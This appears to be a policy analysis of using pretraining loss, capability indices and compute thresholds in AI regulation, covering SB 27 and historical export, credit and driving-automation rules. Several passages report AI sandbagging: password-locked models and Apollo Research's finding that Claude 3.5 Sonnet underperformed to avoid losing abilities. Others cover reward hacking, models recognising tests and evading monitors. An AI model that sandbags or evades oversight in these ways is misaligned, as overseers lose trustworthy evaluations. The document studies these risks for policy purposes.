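The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Moving the limit wouldn't help, because any value that allows GPT-4.5 also allows o3. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only about 0.002. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

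Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the least a model can do. A model with a very low loss will be at least fairly capable, but one with a higher loss may be far more capable than its loss suggests.

Stopping GPT-4.5 still has some merit, because it had less reinforcement learning than o3 and might well have overtaken o3 with equally thorough training. A limit on pretraining would keep developers from building such a strong starting point, whatever they planned to do with it later. But this argument holds only if dangerous abilities require a better starting point. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough, and that more reinforcement learning could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

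Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in *environments*, artificial tasks with automatic scoring, and can learn to exploit loopholes in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of these environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss might therefore slow the growth of capability a little and make the resulting models less safe.

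### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan's main aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He would keep publishing loss figures, but would also track:

- the capability of the finished model, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that the public can't use.

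These measures are closer to what people fear. A capability index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, and a test of evasion addresses a danger that neither loss nor a general index can show. Each has its own problems, though. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the developer can't measure a finished model's capability until the model exists, by which time thieves could steal it and employees may already be using it. Tests of evasion also become less trustworthy if, as Pachocki expects, models get better at recognising tests. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend partly on what researchers would have achieved without it, which nobody can observe.

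The agreement would also need a rule for when the measures disagree. If a company had to stop as soon as any measure crossed its limit, the rule could cover both GPT-4.5 and o3, but a single faulty test could halt a harmless project. If the company had to stop only when every measure crossed its limit, one badly chosen measure could make the agreement useless.

Faisal reports that Kaplan connected his measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. Delays are easy to measure in days or weeks, but applying the proposal would still require deciding which models advance the frontier.

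### How companies could get around a limit on loss

Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, examined a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development.

One worry is that a company could make its model's loss look worse without making the model much weaker. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss would be infinite.

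An auditor would notice that at once, but a subtler change could also work. If a developer trained a model to give one token in twenty only a hundredth of the probability it should have, the loss would rise by 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 0.93 and appear worse than GPT-4o. The developer might be able to reverse the change later with a little extra training.

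Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training data and algorithms to look for such tricks. Auditors could also train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability reappears. Some cases would still be hard to judge. A company might have good technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, but the usual loss figure would then be a poor guide to what the model had learned.

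They also worry about what they call an *overhang*. A limit on loss would stop companies from training better models, but their researchers could keep looking for better algorithms. Those unused discoveries could leak to a company or country that had not accepted the limit. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could be very fast for a while.

For example, suppose the best models would normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and a limit keeps their scores from rising for one year. When the limit ends, companies use the methods they have saved up and gain 12 points in two months, which would normally take nearly ten. People have had a year to prepare with weaker models around, but now have much less time to adapt to each improvement. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on how well they used the year and on how much more dangerous the sudden jump is than a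 gradual rise.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because they think an overhang does net harm only if the later rush outweighs the time gained. That rush may also never happen, since the limit could last or companies could raise it gradually. They expect auditors to notice the worst cheating, and think the industry could then improve the standard. They see the neglect of reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits, not to reject this one. Pachocki admits that loss has no clear link to particular dangers, but they reply that this mainly makes it hard to decide when to impose a limit, and they think the time has already come.

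Larsen and colleagues' case is therefore much stronger for people who agree that AI development should slow down now. Someone who thinks the danger is still several years away has more reason to wait for a better measure. Larsen and colleagues support the agreement only if a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They would be much more enthusiastic if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, so that fewer unused discoveries could build up.

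### Should there be a single speed limit at all?

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has been a durable measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But he repeats Kaplan's warnings that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. He thinks AI's own share in building new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance, and so does people's progress in monitoring AI.

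O'Shei (2026) goes further in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. He argues that predicting text well has no simple relationship with real-world risk, because a loss figure doesn't show how an AI agent will behave once it has access to other computer systems. He would instead test models in isolated environments to see which tasks they complete and whether they stay within their permissions. Such tests are more relevant to safety, but their results depend on the scaffold, the effort setting and the choice of tasks, all of which a company could exploit to pass.

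Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any limit on the capability of models. He would rather slow research, because a company barred from training a stronger model can still learn how to train one. He also argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, companies would have to choose between keeping Pachocki's limit indefinitely and lifting it without the assurance it was meant to provide. An agreement could reduce this problem by naming, before any company reaches the limit, the tests that a new monitoring method must pass.

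Pachocki's proposal, which people call a speed limit, is a ceiling that companies would raise in steps. A ceiling requires only that the measure rank models in the right order. A true speed limit, such as "no more than 10 points a year", would also require each point to mean the same amount of progress, and no one has shown this for any existing capability scale. Loss would be easier to use as a ceiling than as a speed limit, but it can still rank models in the wrong order, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 shows.

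The best argument for a single number is that companies which distrust each other may find it easier to accept one loss figure, calculated on a shared text, than a panel's judgement about several kinds of evidence. Davidmanheim, despite his criticisms, thinks loss would be harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. But he thinks limiting pretraining alone is not enough, and would prefer to stop all training until there are agreed rules.

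### California's SB 27

In December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would slow AI research directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who describe the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, strongly support it and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their criticisms are more informative than their praise.

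The main limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including computing and staff, in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The table shows what each part of the bill would do and what someone would have to measure.

| Part of the bill | Effect | What someone would have to measure |
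|---|---|---|
| Cap on research computing, from April 2027 | Limits the share of a company's computing that it may use for frontier research | Operations used for research, divided by all operations |
| Delay on internal use, from April 2027 | Stops a company from using a new model for frontier research for a set period | Time since the model last changed, and whether it took more than 10^25 operations to train |
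| Powers of the state's Office of Emergency Services, from July 2027 | Lets officials limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or require a minimum amount of computing for safety | Depends on the limit; a minimum for safety would require records of how companies use their computing |
| "Frontier visibility reports" | Makes companies publish information about their progress | Model capabilities, employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, and the division of computing between uses |

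The cap on computing would cover training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill doesn't yet give a percentage. If a company uses 60% of its computing for research and the cap is 40%, it would have to cut its research computing by a third. But if it then doubled its total computing, 40% of the new total would be a third more than it used for research before the cap. A cap on the share slows research compared with what the company could otherwise do, but it doesn't limit the total amount of computing used for research.

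Each developer could also choose how to count its operations. A company might use half its chips for research and half to serve customers. If the chips serving customers use a simpler number format that allows twice as many operations per second, the reported research share falls from 50% to 33%, although the research has not changed. Lifland and colleagues note that companies with a wider mix of chips would have more room to do this, so the rule would also be unfair.

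The delay on internal use resembles Amodei's waiting period, and its length is also undecided. During the delay, a company could train and test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. The delay would start when the model's parameters last changed, so any further change would restart it.

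This rule is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. It needs no capability score, since officials would only have to know when the model last changed and what the company used it for. But Lifland and colleagues think the definition of forbidden research is somewhat vague. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to fix a bug in a customer product and then use the same fix in the training software.

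The biggest weakness Lifland and colleagues see is that the delay and the cap cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with smaller models, and they think a new model below the line may already be better than the older, larger ones that a delay of several months would allow. DeepSeek R1, for example, was a strong model well below that line. At the rental prices used in the previous section, a run just below the line would cost about $14 million, a very small sum for a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research. Lifland and colleagues want the legislature to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models.

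A company might even avoid becoming a very large frontier developer by moving enough of its research to smaller models, because only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion threshold. Large developers could also give start-ups access to their newest models for research. The start-ups would face no delay, their computing would not count towards the large developer's cap, and their discoveries might reach the large developer.

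The broad powers of the Office of Emergency Services could help close such gaps without a new law. But officials would need a way to measure the rate of progress in order to limit it, and they would face the same choice as Pachocki and Kaplan. The visibility reports would give them capability results and surveys of how much AI helps researchers. A rise in both would be better evidence of faster progress than a rise in only one, but employees who knew their answers could slow their company might give lower estimates.

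Lifland and colleagues think that, quite optimistically, the bill could gain about a year for safety research and for national and international agreements. They also fear it could come too late. One member of their group thinks AI is about as likely as not to reach the level of a superhuman researcher by May 2027, a month after the main limits would begin, and the others expect this later that year.

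Companies that broke the rules could face court orders and fines. The maximum fine per violation per day would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. Only the state's attorney general could bring a case, and the evidence might be hard to get. The visibility reports, which show how companies divide their computing, would not have to be independently checked until October 2028. For the first 18 months of the cap, the state could not audit the companies and would depend on the figures they chose to report.

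## What happens to a measure after it is written into law

Under SB 27, a company could lower its reported share of research computing by changing how it counts its chips' operations, without doing less research. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People usually repeat this observation, known as *Goodhart's law*, in a broader form that comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: once people aim at a measure, it stops measuring well.

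Goodhart's law doesn't always hold. IBM updated its face-recognition system after the Gender Shades audit, and both the system and its score improved. Companies usually take the cheapest route to the score they want, so a measure stays useful as long as real improvement costs less than faking it.

Goodhart's law describes good measures that get worse once they become targets, but some measures are unsuitable from the start. None of the questions in MMLU tests whether a model can evade human oversight, so a rule that used MMLU to detect that ability would fail on its first day, even if every developer were honest. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats such gaps as a more basic problem than disagreement between graders, because a regulator cannot judge compliance from the wrong questions, however consistently they are graded. SWE-bench Verified was a better proxy because it used real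 programming problems, but it lost much of its value once models had seen the answers in training.

A regulator trying to tell a poor proxy from a corrupted one can check how well the measure predicted real performance before anyone had a reason to aim for a high score. Writing new questions may repair a corrupted test, but it won't help if the test never measured the right thing.

A measure can go wrong in four ways after it enters a law:

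- **Ageing:** technology changes until the number no longer separates the cases the legislature cared about. This can happen even if nobody tries to get around the rule.
- **Optimisation:** companies change their products or their reporting to get the score they want, as Goodhart's law predicts.
- **Substitution:** officials check the number and stop asking the question behind it.
- **Capture:** whoever maintains the measure gains power over the companies it applies to, and those companies try to influence it.

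All four have happened in older areas of American regulation.

### Limits on computer exports

In the 1990s, the US government required licences to export powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the computers could help design weapons. It measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the limit from 195 MTOPS, and many more increases followed. The table's figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The figures from 1996 onwards are the limits for civilian buyers in these countries.

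| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The government had little choice but to raise it as computers got faster. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit many exporters would have needed a licence to sell an ordinary office machine to China.

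Raising the limit didn't solve the other problem, that buyers could link small computers together. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from machines that needed no licence, when the limit was 28,000. GAO quoted a government laboratory's warning that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". In 2024, Governor Newsom used nearly the same words about SB 1047's compute threshold.

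A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor measure, but Congress wrote it into a statute two years later. The president then had to justify certain increases in the MTOPS threshold in a report to Congress and wait six months before they took effect. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. In January 2001, President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because no meaningful measure existed, but he kept them because the statute required them.

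The reports to Congress are an example of substitution. They were supposed to explain what a foreign military could do with faster computers. GAO found that they concentrated on which machines other countries could already get, and did not explain how specific military uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the next increase, which raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, that increase reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of the new processors reached exactly that limit.

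The government finally replaced the measure in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted calculations on short numbers, which could make a cheap computer look up to twice as good at scientific work as it was. The new measure counts only calculations on long numbers, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for *vector* supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other machines. Machines that scored above 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second needed a licence. With a peak of 1 trillion operations per second, a vector machine scored 0.9 trillion and was over the limit, while a cluster scored only 0.3 trillion.

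Old thresholds were hard to remove completely. One anti-terrorism control still applied above 6 MTOPS, roughly the power of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, and officials converted that threshold to 0.00001 in the new unit. Another part of the rules had kept an exemption for computers of up to 500 MTOPS, which had no effect once the controls began at 2,000. The new measure's limits also became outdated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security raised them in 2016, after the president had again reported to Congress under the old statute.

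When faster hardware made the MTOPS limits too strict, the government could correct this by raising them. A compute threshold for AI models differs in an important way, because it can become too strict and too lax at once, so neither raising nor lowering it fixes both errors. Much like a cluster of computers, a team of smaller models may do work that none could do alone, and a threshold applied to each model separately does not account for this.

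### Chips built to fit under a limit

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips used to train AI. The rule applied to a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score combined the number of operations per second with the length of the numbers involved.

Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. A month later the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" (Euronews, 2022). It later modified its faster H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so chips made to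 comply with the rule helped produce the model family that alarmed investors in January 2025.

This optimisation was legal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that officials believed such chips could offer "nearly comparable" training ability. In October 2023, the government dropped the data-exchange limit and restricted data-centre chips with a processing score of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their *performance density* was 5.92 or more. Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Officials added it to stop buyers from using a larger number of smaller chips instead, and said it would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

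But designers could then optimise for density too. A chip that scores 2,000 and has an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a full licence for export to China. If the designer spreads the same circuits over 600 square millimetres, the density falls to 3.3 and lighter rules apply. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of these lighter controls began.

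The chip rules also count calculations on short numbers, which the 2006 measure excluded. Speed on those calculations is a poor guide to a computer's value for traditional scientific work, but AI training depends on them, so a measure that suits one danger can be a poor proxy for another.

Nvidia had to make the A800 worse in at least one respect, and anyone with the chip could measure the difference. But an AI developer may be able to lower a model's test score without weakening the model. A chip's specifications are also largely fixed when it leaves the factory, whereas further training can push a model past a limit months after the developer tested it.

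### Credit ratings in financial rules

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936, federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, but counted only those from "nationally recognized" agencies. By the end of 2000, mergers had left three firms with that status, and the companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings.

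The rules made a high rating valuable in itself. From 2002, a US bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities rated AAA or AA. By turning loans into highly rated securities, banks could support two and a half times as much lending with the same capital. They designed the securities to reach those ratings, often using the rating agencies' own models.

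The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crash, reported that Moody's gave its AAA rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. Optimisation played a part, but much of the damage came from substitution. Banks and regulators used the rating in place of their own judgement about whether a security was safe, so the same mistake affected thousands of institutions at once. The rating agencies had also gained power, because a bond without a rating from one of them was much harder to sell.

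In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness. For banks' bond holdings, the new test was whether the borrower had "adequate capacity" to meet its commitments. The SEC was still removing ratings from one of its rules in 2023. For loans to foreign governments, US bank regulators replaced ratings with the OECD's country risk classifications, another scale set by an outside body.

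AI developers don't need a score from any particular evaluator to sell a model, and they don't pay Epoch AI for a place on its index. Google DeepMind did fund the research behind the index, and OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. An index that decided legal duties would give its publisher far more power, and developers far more reason to fund it.

AI capability scores are also harder to check than credit ratings. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will repay, and people eventually find out. No such event shows whether a model that scored 160 on a general index should have scored 155. Errors in a capability score written into law could therefore last longer than errors in credit ratings did.

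### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering association, published six levels of driving automation in 2014. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but a person must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car needs no human backup within its permitted conditions. SAE described the levels as "technical rather than legal", but the US road safety agency adopted them in 2016. California regulations adopted in 2018 require companies to have a permit to test cars at Level 3 or above on public roads.

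A driving system's automation level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, so a company can choose Level 2 by telling drivers to stay alert. In letters to California officials in late 2020, Tesla classed its city-driving feature as Level 2, which needed no permit. It sold the same software to customers as "Full Self-Driving". California approved a Level 3 system from Mercedes in 2023, but it worked only on certain motorways at up to 40 miles per hour, while Tesla's Level 2 feature attempted far more kinds of driving.

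The company optimised in two directions, making a modest claim to the regulator and a grand one to buyers. Other companies advertised "Level 2+", which is not an SAE level. Substitution also occurred when drivers took the level or the product's name as a sign of how safely the car could drive itself.

Officials did not always accept a company's own classification. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a test permit and argued that its cars needed none because a person supervised them. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Since 2021, the federal agency has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 or higher, so it gets some safety data whether or not a car needs a California permit.

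Capture was weaker in California, where the 2018 regulations referred to the September 2016 edition of the SAE standard. SAE's 2018 and 2021 revisions therefore did not automatically change state law.

SAE levels describe how a person and a machine share the driving, whereas a capability score describes what the machine can do, so an AI developer can't lower its model's score by announcing that the user is responsible. The developer might still try Uber's argument under SB 53, which covers the risk that a model will carry out a cyberattack "without meaningful human oversight". A company could say that an employee was supervising the model, even if that employee only clicked "approve".

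### How benchmarks would fare in a law

None of the AI laws described earlier sets a pass mark on a benchmark, but Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the EU AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the UK's testing programme all rely to some extent on valid benchmark results. If the tests are too easy or developers have tuned their systems to them, a system could win approval despite being more dangerous than its score suggests.

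This overstates how much depends on benchmarks today, since both the Act and the order used training compute for their main thresholds. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) also overstates the Act's requirements when it says that high-risk systems must be benchmarked for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act requires an appropriate level of each and directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Still, the warning applies to any law that adopts a capability threshold, and to companies' own safety frameworks, which already rely on test results.

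Esposito and Zhang describe a test score with a simple formula:

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

A benchmark's validity is high when many of its questions are near the limit of what the best models can do and developers haven't trained on them. As models improve, fewer questions meet those conditions, and validity falls. If it halves, random noise in the scores doubles.

Suppose two models can both answer 90 of a benchmark's 100 questions because those have become easy. Model A can solve six of the other ten and model B can solve four, so A leads by 96 to 94. If B's developer trained it on the answers to three questions it would otherwise have missed, contaminating 3% of the test, B wins by 97 to 96.

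A regulator could reduce noise by running more tests, but that would not remove the bias that comes from training on the answers. Esposito and Zhang's main result about declining precision covers only noise. Bias is the bigger problem for a law, because it favours companies that tune for the test over those that don't.

Replacing old questions is expensive, because only very good experts can write questions that the best models fail. Esposito and Zhang cite pay data from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators, on more than 1,000 professionals. Those who did the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those who did the easiest quarter. This suggests that such expertise is scarce, but it isn't evidence that any regulator has approved a dangerous model because of a bad benchmark. micro1 would benefit if governments paid for more expert evaluation.

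Writing new test questions might not be fast enough either. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The US government took a year to rewrite its 2022 chip rule, even though it knew within weeks how Nvidia had got around it. A law with a threshold of 50% on SWE-Bench Pro could have gone from covering no models to covering many of the leading ones before officials finished their first revision.

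In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company can raise its score by improving its product, tuning it for the test or influencing what the test contains. The higher the stakes, the more it gains from all three. Getting the test to include subjects its AI systems are good at, or to keep old questions that suit them, helps a company as much as getting scores changed. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observed cases, but the credit-rating agencies show how much power a legal role can give to whoever keeps the scores.

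Even an honest index publisher could change a model's legal status by revising its method. When Epoch AI changed its method, scores for the stronger models moved by about 1 point on average. Kimi K3 scores 157.3, so if a law had set its threshold at 158, a routine revision of that size could have moved the model across it.

### Evidence that developers tune for tests

Developers already tune for tests that have no legal force. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of Llama 4, which Meta tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks. In April 2025, an experimental version ranked second on LMArena. The publicly released version later entered the same ranking at about 32nd.

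Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best result can gain a lot by luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good, but chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true level on average.

Developers can also make a model look more capable by choosing which tests to report. DeepSeek's selection made its V4 model look about six months more advanced than CAISI's tests did. *Deprecating Benchmarks* points out that developers have little reason to retire a test that makes their models look good, because retiring it would disrupt rankings and cast doubt on earlier claims.

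In these cases, the rewards were publicity and customers. *The Benchmark Trap* lists downloads, citations and public trust as further rewards, and argues that they lead researchers to build whatever scores well on the tests. A legal benefit for high scores, such as easier access to government contracts, would strengthen an already strong incentive.

### When a low score pays

Most proposed AI rules place extra duties on more capable models, which would give developers a reason to seek low scores. A developer that wanted to avoid those duties could test its model with poor tools, at a low effort setting or with few attempts. Suppose a law covers any model that can break into a certain kind of computer system, and a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts. If the developer runs the test once, it has a 90% chance of reporting a failure. If it has to run the test 20 times, the chance of no successes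 falls to about 12%.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers could train a model to do well on ordinary tests but hide its knowledge of dangerous subjects unless the user supplied a password. A developer can also make a model's pretraining loss look worse without weakening the model much.

A model may also underperform without its developer intending it. In December 2024, the evaluator Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic questions along with a document saying that a high score would lead to the removal of its mathematical ability. The model got about a third of the questions right, compared with nearly all of them when the document encouraged high scores. The setting was artificial and the model is old, but the result means that an honest company could report a score that is too low.

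Customers provide some protection against sandbagging. A developer that advertises its model's programming scores can't easily tell a regulator that the model is bad at programming, as long as customers and the regulator use the same test. Tesla could make different claims to its regulator and its customers partly because the SAE level and the product's name were separate labels. The protection is much weaker for an ability such as helping to make a biological weapon, where regulators most need scores they can trust. Few legitimate customers want that ability, so a developer loses almost nothing by reporting a low score.

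### The case for writing a measure into law anyway

A legislature might instead prefer to let officials decide case by case which models are dangerous, which would leave companies with no published limit to design around. The US government did something similar in April 2025, when it told Nvidia by letter that the company now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The government acted much faster than it had against the A800, and Nvidia warned that the decision could cost the company $5.5 billion.

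Three months later, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Outsiders had no published standard for judging whether the chip had been too dangerous in April or whether anything had changed by August.

A public number makes such bargaining harder to hide. GAO could show that the MTOPS limits were failing by comparing 70,000 with 28,000, which anyone could check. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations was useful evidence against SB 53's threshold because the law states that figure. Critics would have found it much harder to prove that an official's unstated idea of a powerful model was out of date.

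Public rules also give companies and their rivals something specific to argue about. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responds to 43 sets of comments on the 2022 chip rule. Several commenters pointed out that companies could calculate the processing score in more than one way, and the Bureau rewrote the definition. One complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. The Bureau disagreed, but the new version added performance density and more chip categories, so fixing a loophole can make a rule harder to follow.

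A number is also easier to enforce. A court can decide from a company's records whether it used more than 10^26 operations, without first deciding what "powerful" means. Supporters of MTOPS made a similar argument, which McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise as "an imperfect benchmark is better than no benchmark". MTOPS gave exporters and officials a common way to classify computers while they looked for something better.

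That argument is strongest when the law uses the number for a limited purpose. If a compute threshold determines only which companies must report to the state, officials can still use other evidence to judge how dangerous a model is. But if a pass mark determined whether a model counted as safe to release, officials could easily come to rely on it as banks relied on AAA ratings, and developers would have far more to gain by tuning their models for the test.

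## Designing rules so that the measure can be corrected

Even a threshold used only to determine who has to report will go out of date. A legislature can decide in advance who may change the threshold, how quickly and on what evidence, though each way of doing so has a drawback.

### Statute, regulation or technical standard

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold of 10^26 operations in statute, so although a state department reviews the law's definitions every year, only the legislature can change the threshold, as AB 1 would do. Earlier proposals would have given officials more power. Amendments to SB 1047 would have let a new state body update the definition of a "covered model" from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. Another Assembly analysis shows that an early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer". With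 a power like the one in the SB 1047 amendments, officials could have started revising the threshold as soon as Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models took.

A statute has the authority of an elected legislature, and a company can't easily get it changed without anyone noticing. An agency can usually change a regulation faster than a legislature can change a statute, and the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds in a similar way. But rewriting the 2022 chip rule still took a year, and a court can strike down a change that exceeds the agency's powers.

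A law can also leave the details to a technical standard, a document in which experts agree on how to do something. A standard can specify a test's scaffold, effort setting and number of attempts, which would be far too much detail for a statute. But companies employ many of the experts who write standards, and standards bodies often charge for access to their standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public should have free access to certain toy-safety standards because they were part of EU law.

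A legislature could put the duty and its purpose in the statute, the numerical threshold in a regulation and the test procedure in a standard. Experts could then fix a faulty test without reopening the argument about whom the law should cover.

### A dated or a current version

A law that cites a standard can name one edition or accept whichever is current. US federal regulations can incorporate only the specific edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. This stops a private body from changing the law by revising its standard, but officials have to act every time they want to adopt a revision.

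Citing a dated version of an index like the ECI is awkward because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive. If a regulation cited the index as it stood on 1 January 2027, someone would have to keep that day's benchmark difficulties and slopes and use them to score each later model. This would work until the best models became too capable for the old benchmarks to measure. Citing the current version avoids that problem, but a routine revision could then change a company's legal duties overnight. One compromise is for each new version to take effect after 90 days unless the regulator objects.

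### Fixed and moving thresholds

A legislature can also write a formula that moves the threshold automatically. US merger law, for example, requires companies to notify the government of deals above a certain value, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000. That figure now changes every year with the size of the economy, without a new vote, and had reached $126.4 million by 2025. Lawyers can predict the next year's figure fairly well.

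A similar formula for AI could lower the compute threshold each year to offset better algorithms. A threshold of 10^26 operations that fell to a third of its value every year would be about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. But if algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, the right threshold would be 1.25 × 10^25, more than three times higher. A formula for AI would need regular checks because estimates of algorithmic progress come from a few researchers and are very uncertain, whereas the size of the economy is an official statistic.

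### Presumptions that developers can rebut

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. This helps a company with a large but mediocre model, but it requires officials who can judge technical arguments and favours companies that can afford to make them. The Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense because the developer has most of the evidence. To limit repeated challenges, it also requires the developer to wait at least six months after the Commission designates a model before asking for a reassessment.

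A right to rebut can only remove models from the law's coverage. Officials also need the power to add small but capable models that the law misses. The Commission has this power, but California's officials do not.

### Joining measures with "or" or "and"

Suppose a compute threshold misses 30% of dangerous models and covers 20% of harmless ones, while a capability test misses 20% and covers 10%. If their errors are independent, the combined rules perform as follows.

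| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 30% | 20% |
| Capability test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Compute or capability | 6% | 28% |
| Compute and capability | 44% | 2% |

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Both measures could miss a small model that a developer has trained to hide its abilities, so the "or" rule would probably miss more than 6%.

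The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how easily companies can avoid the rule. Under an "and" rule, they only need to get below one of the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800. An "or" rule suits duties that cost little to meet, such as reporting, because covering a harmless model does little damage. The case for "and" is stronger when the duties are expensive.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a legislature to revisit a measure, but not necessarily to make a considered decision. Congress let the Export Administration Act, the law behind the American computer controls, lapse in 1994 and 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force.

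Letting the number expire while keeping the duty is safer than letting the whole law expire. For example, a law could set a threshold of 10^26 for two years, after which it would fall to 10^25 unless an agency chose another figure and published its reasons. Companies would then have an incentive to help with the review. If the whole law expired, companies that disliked it could gain by delaying the review.

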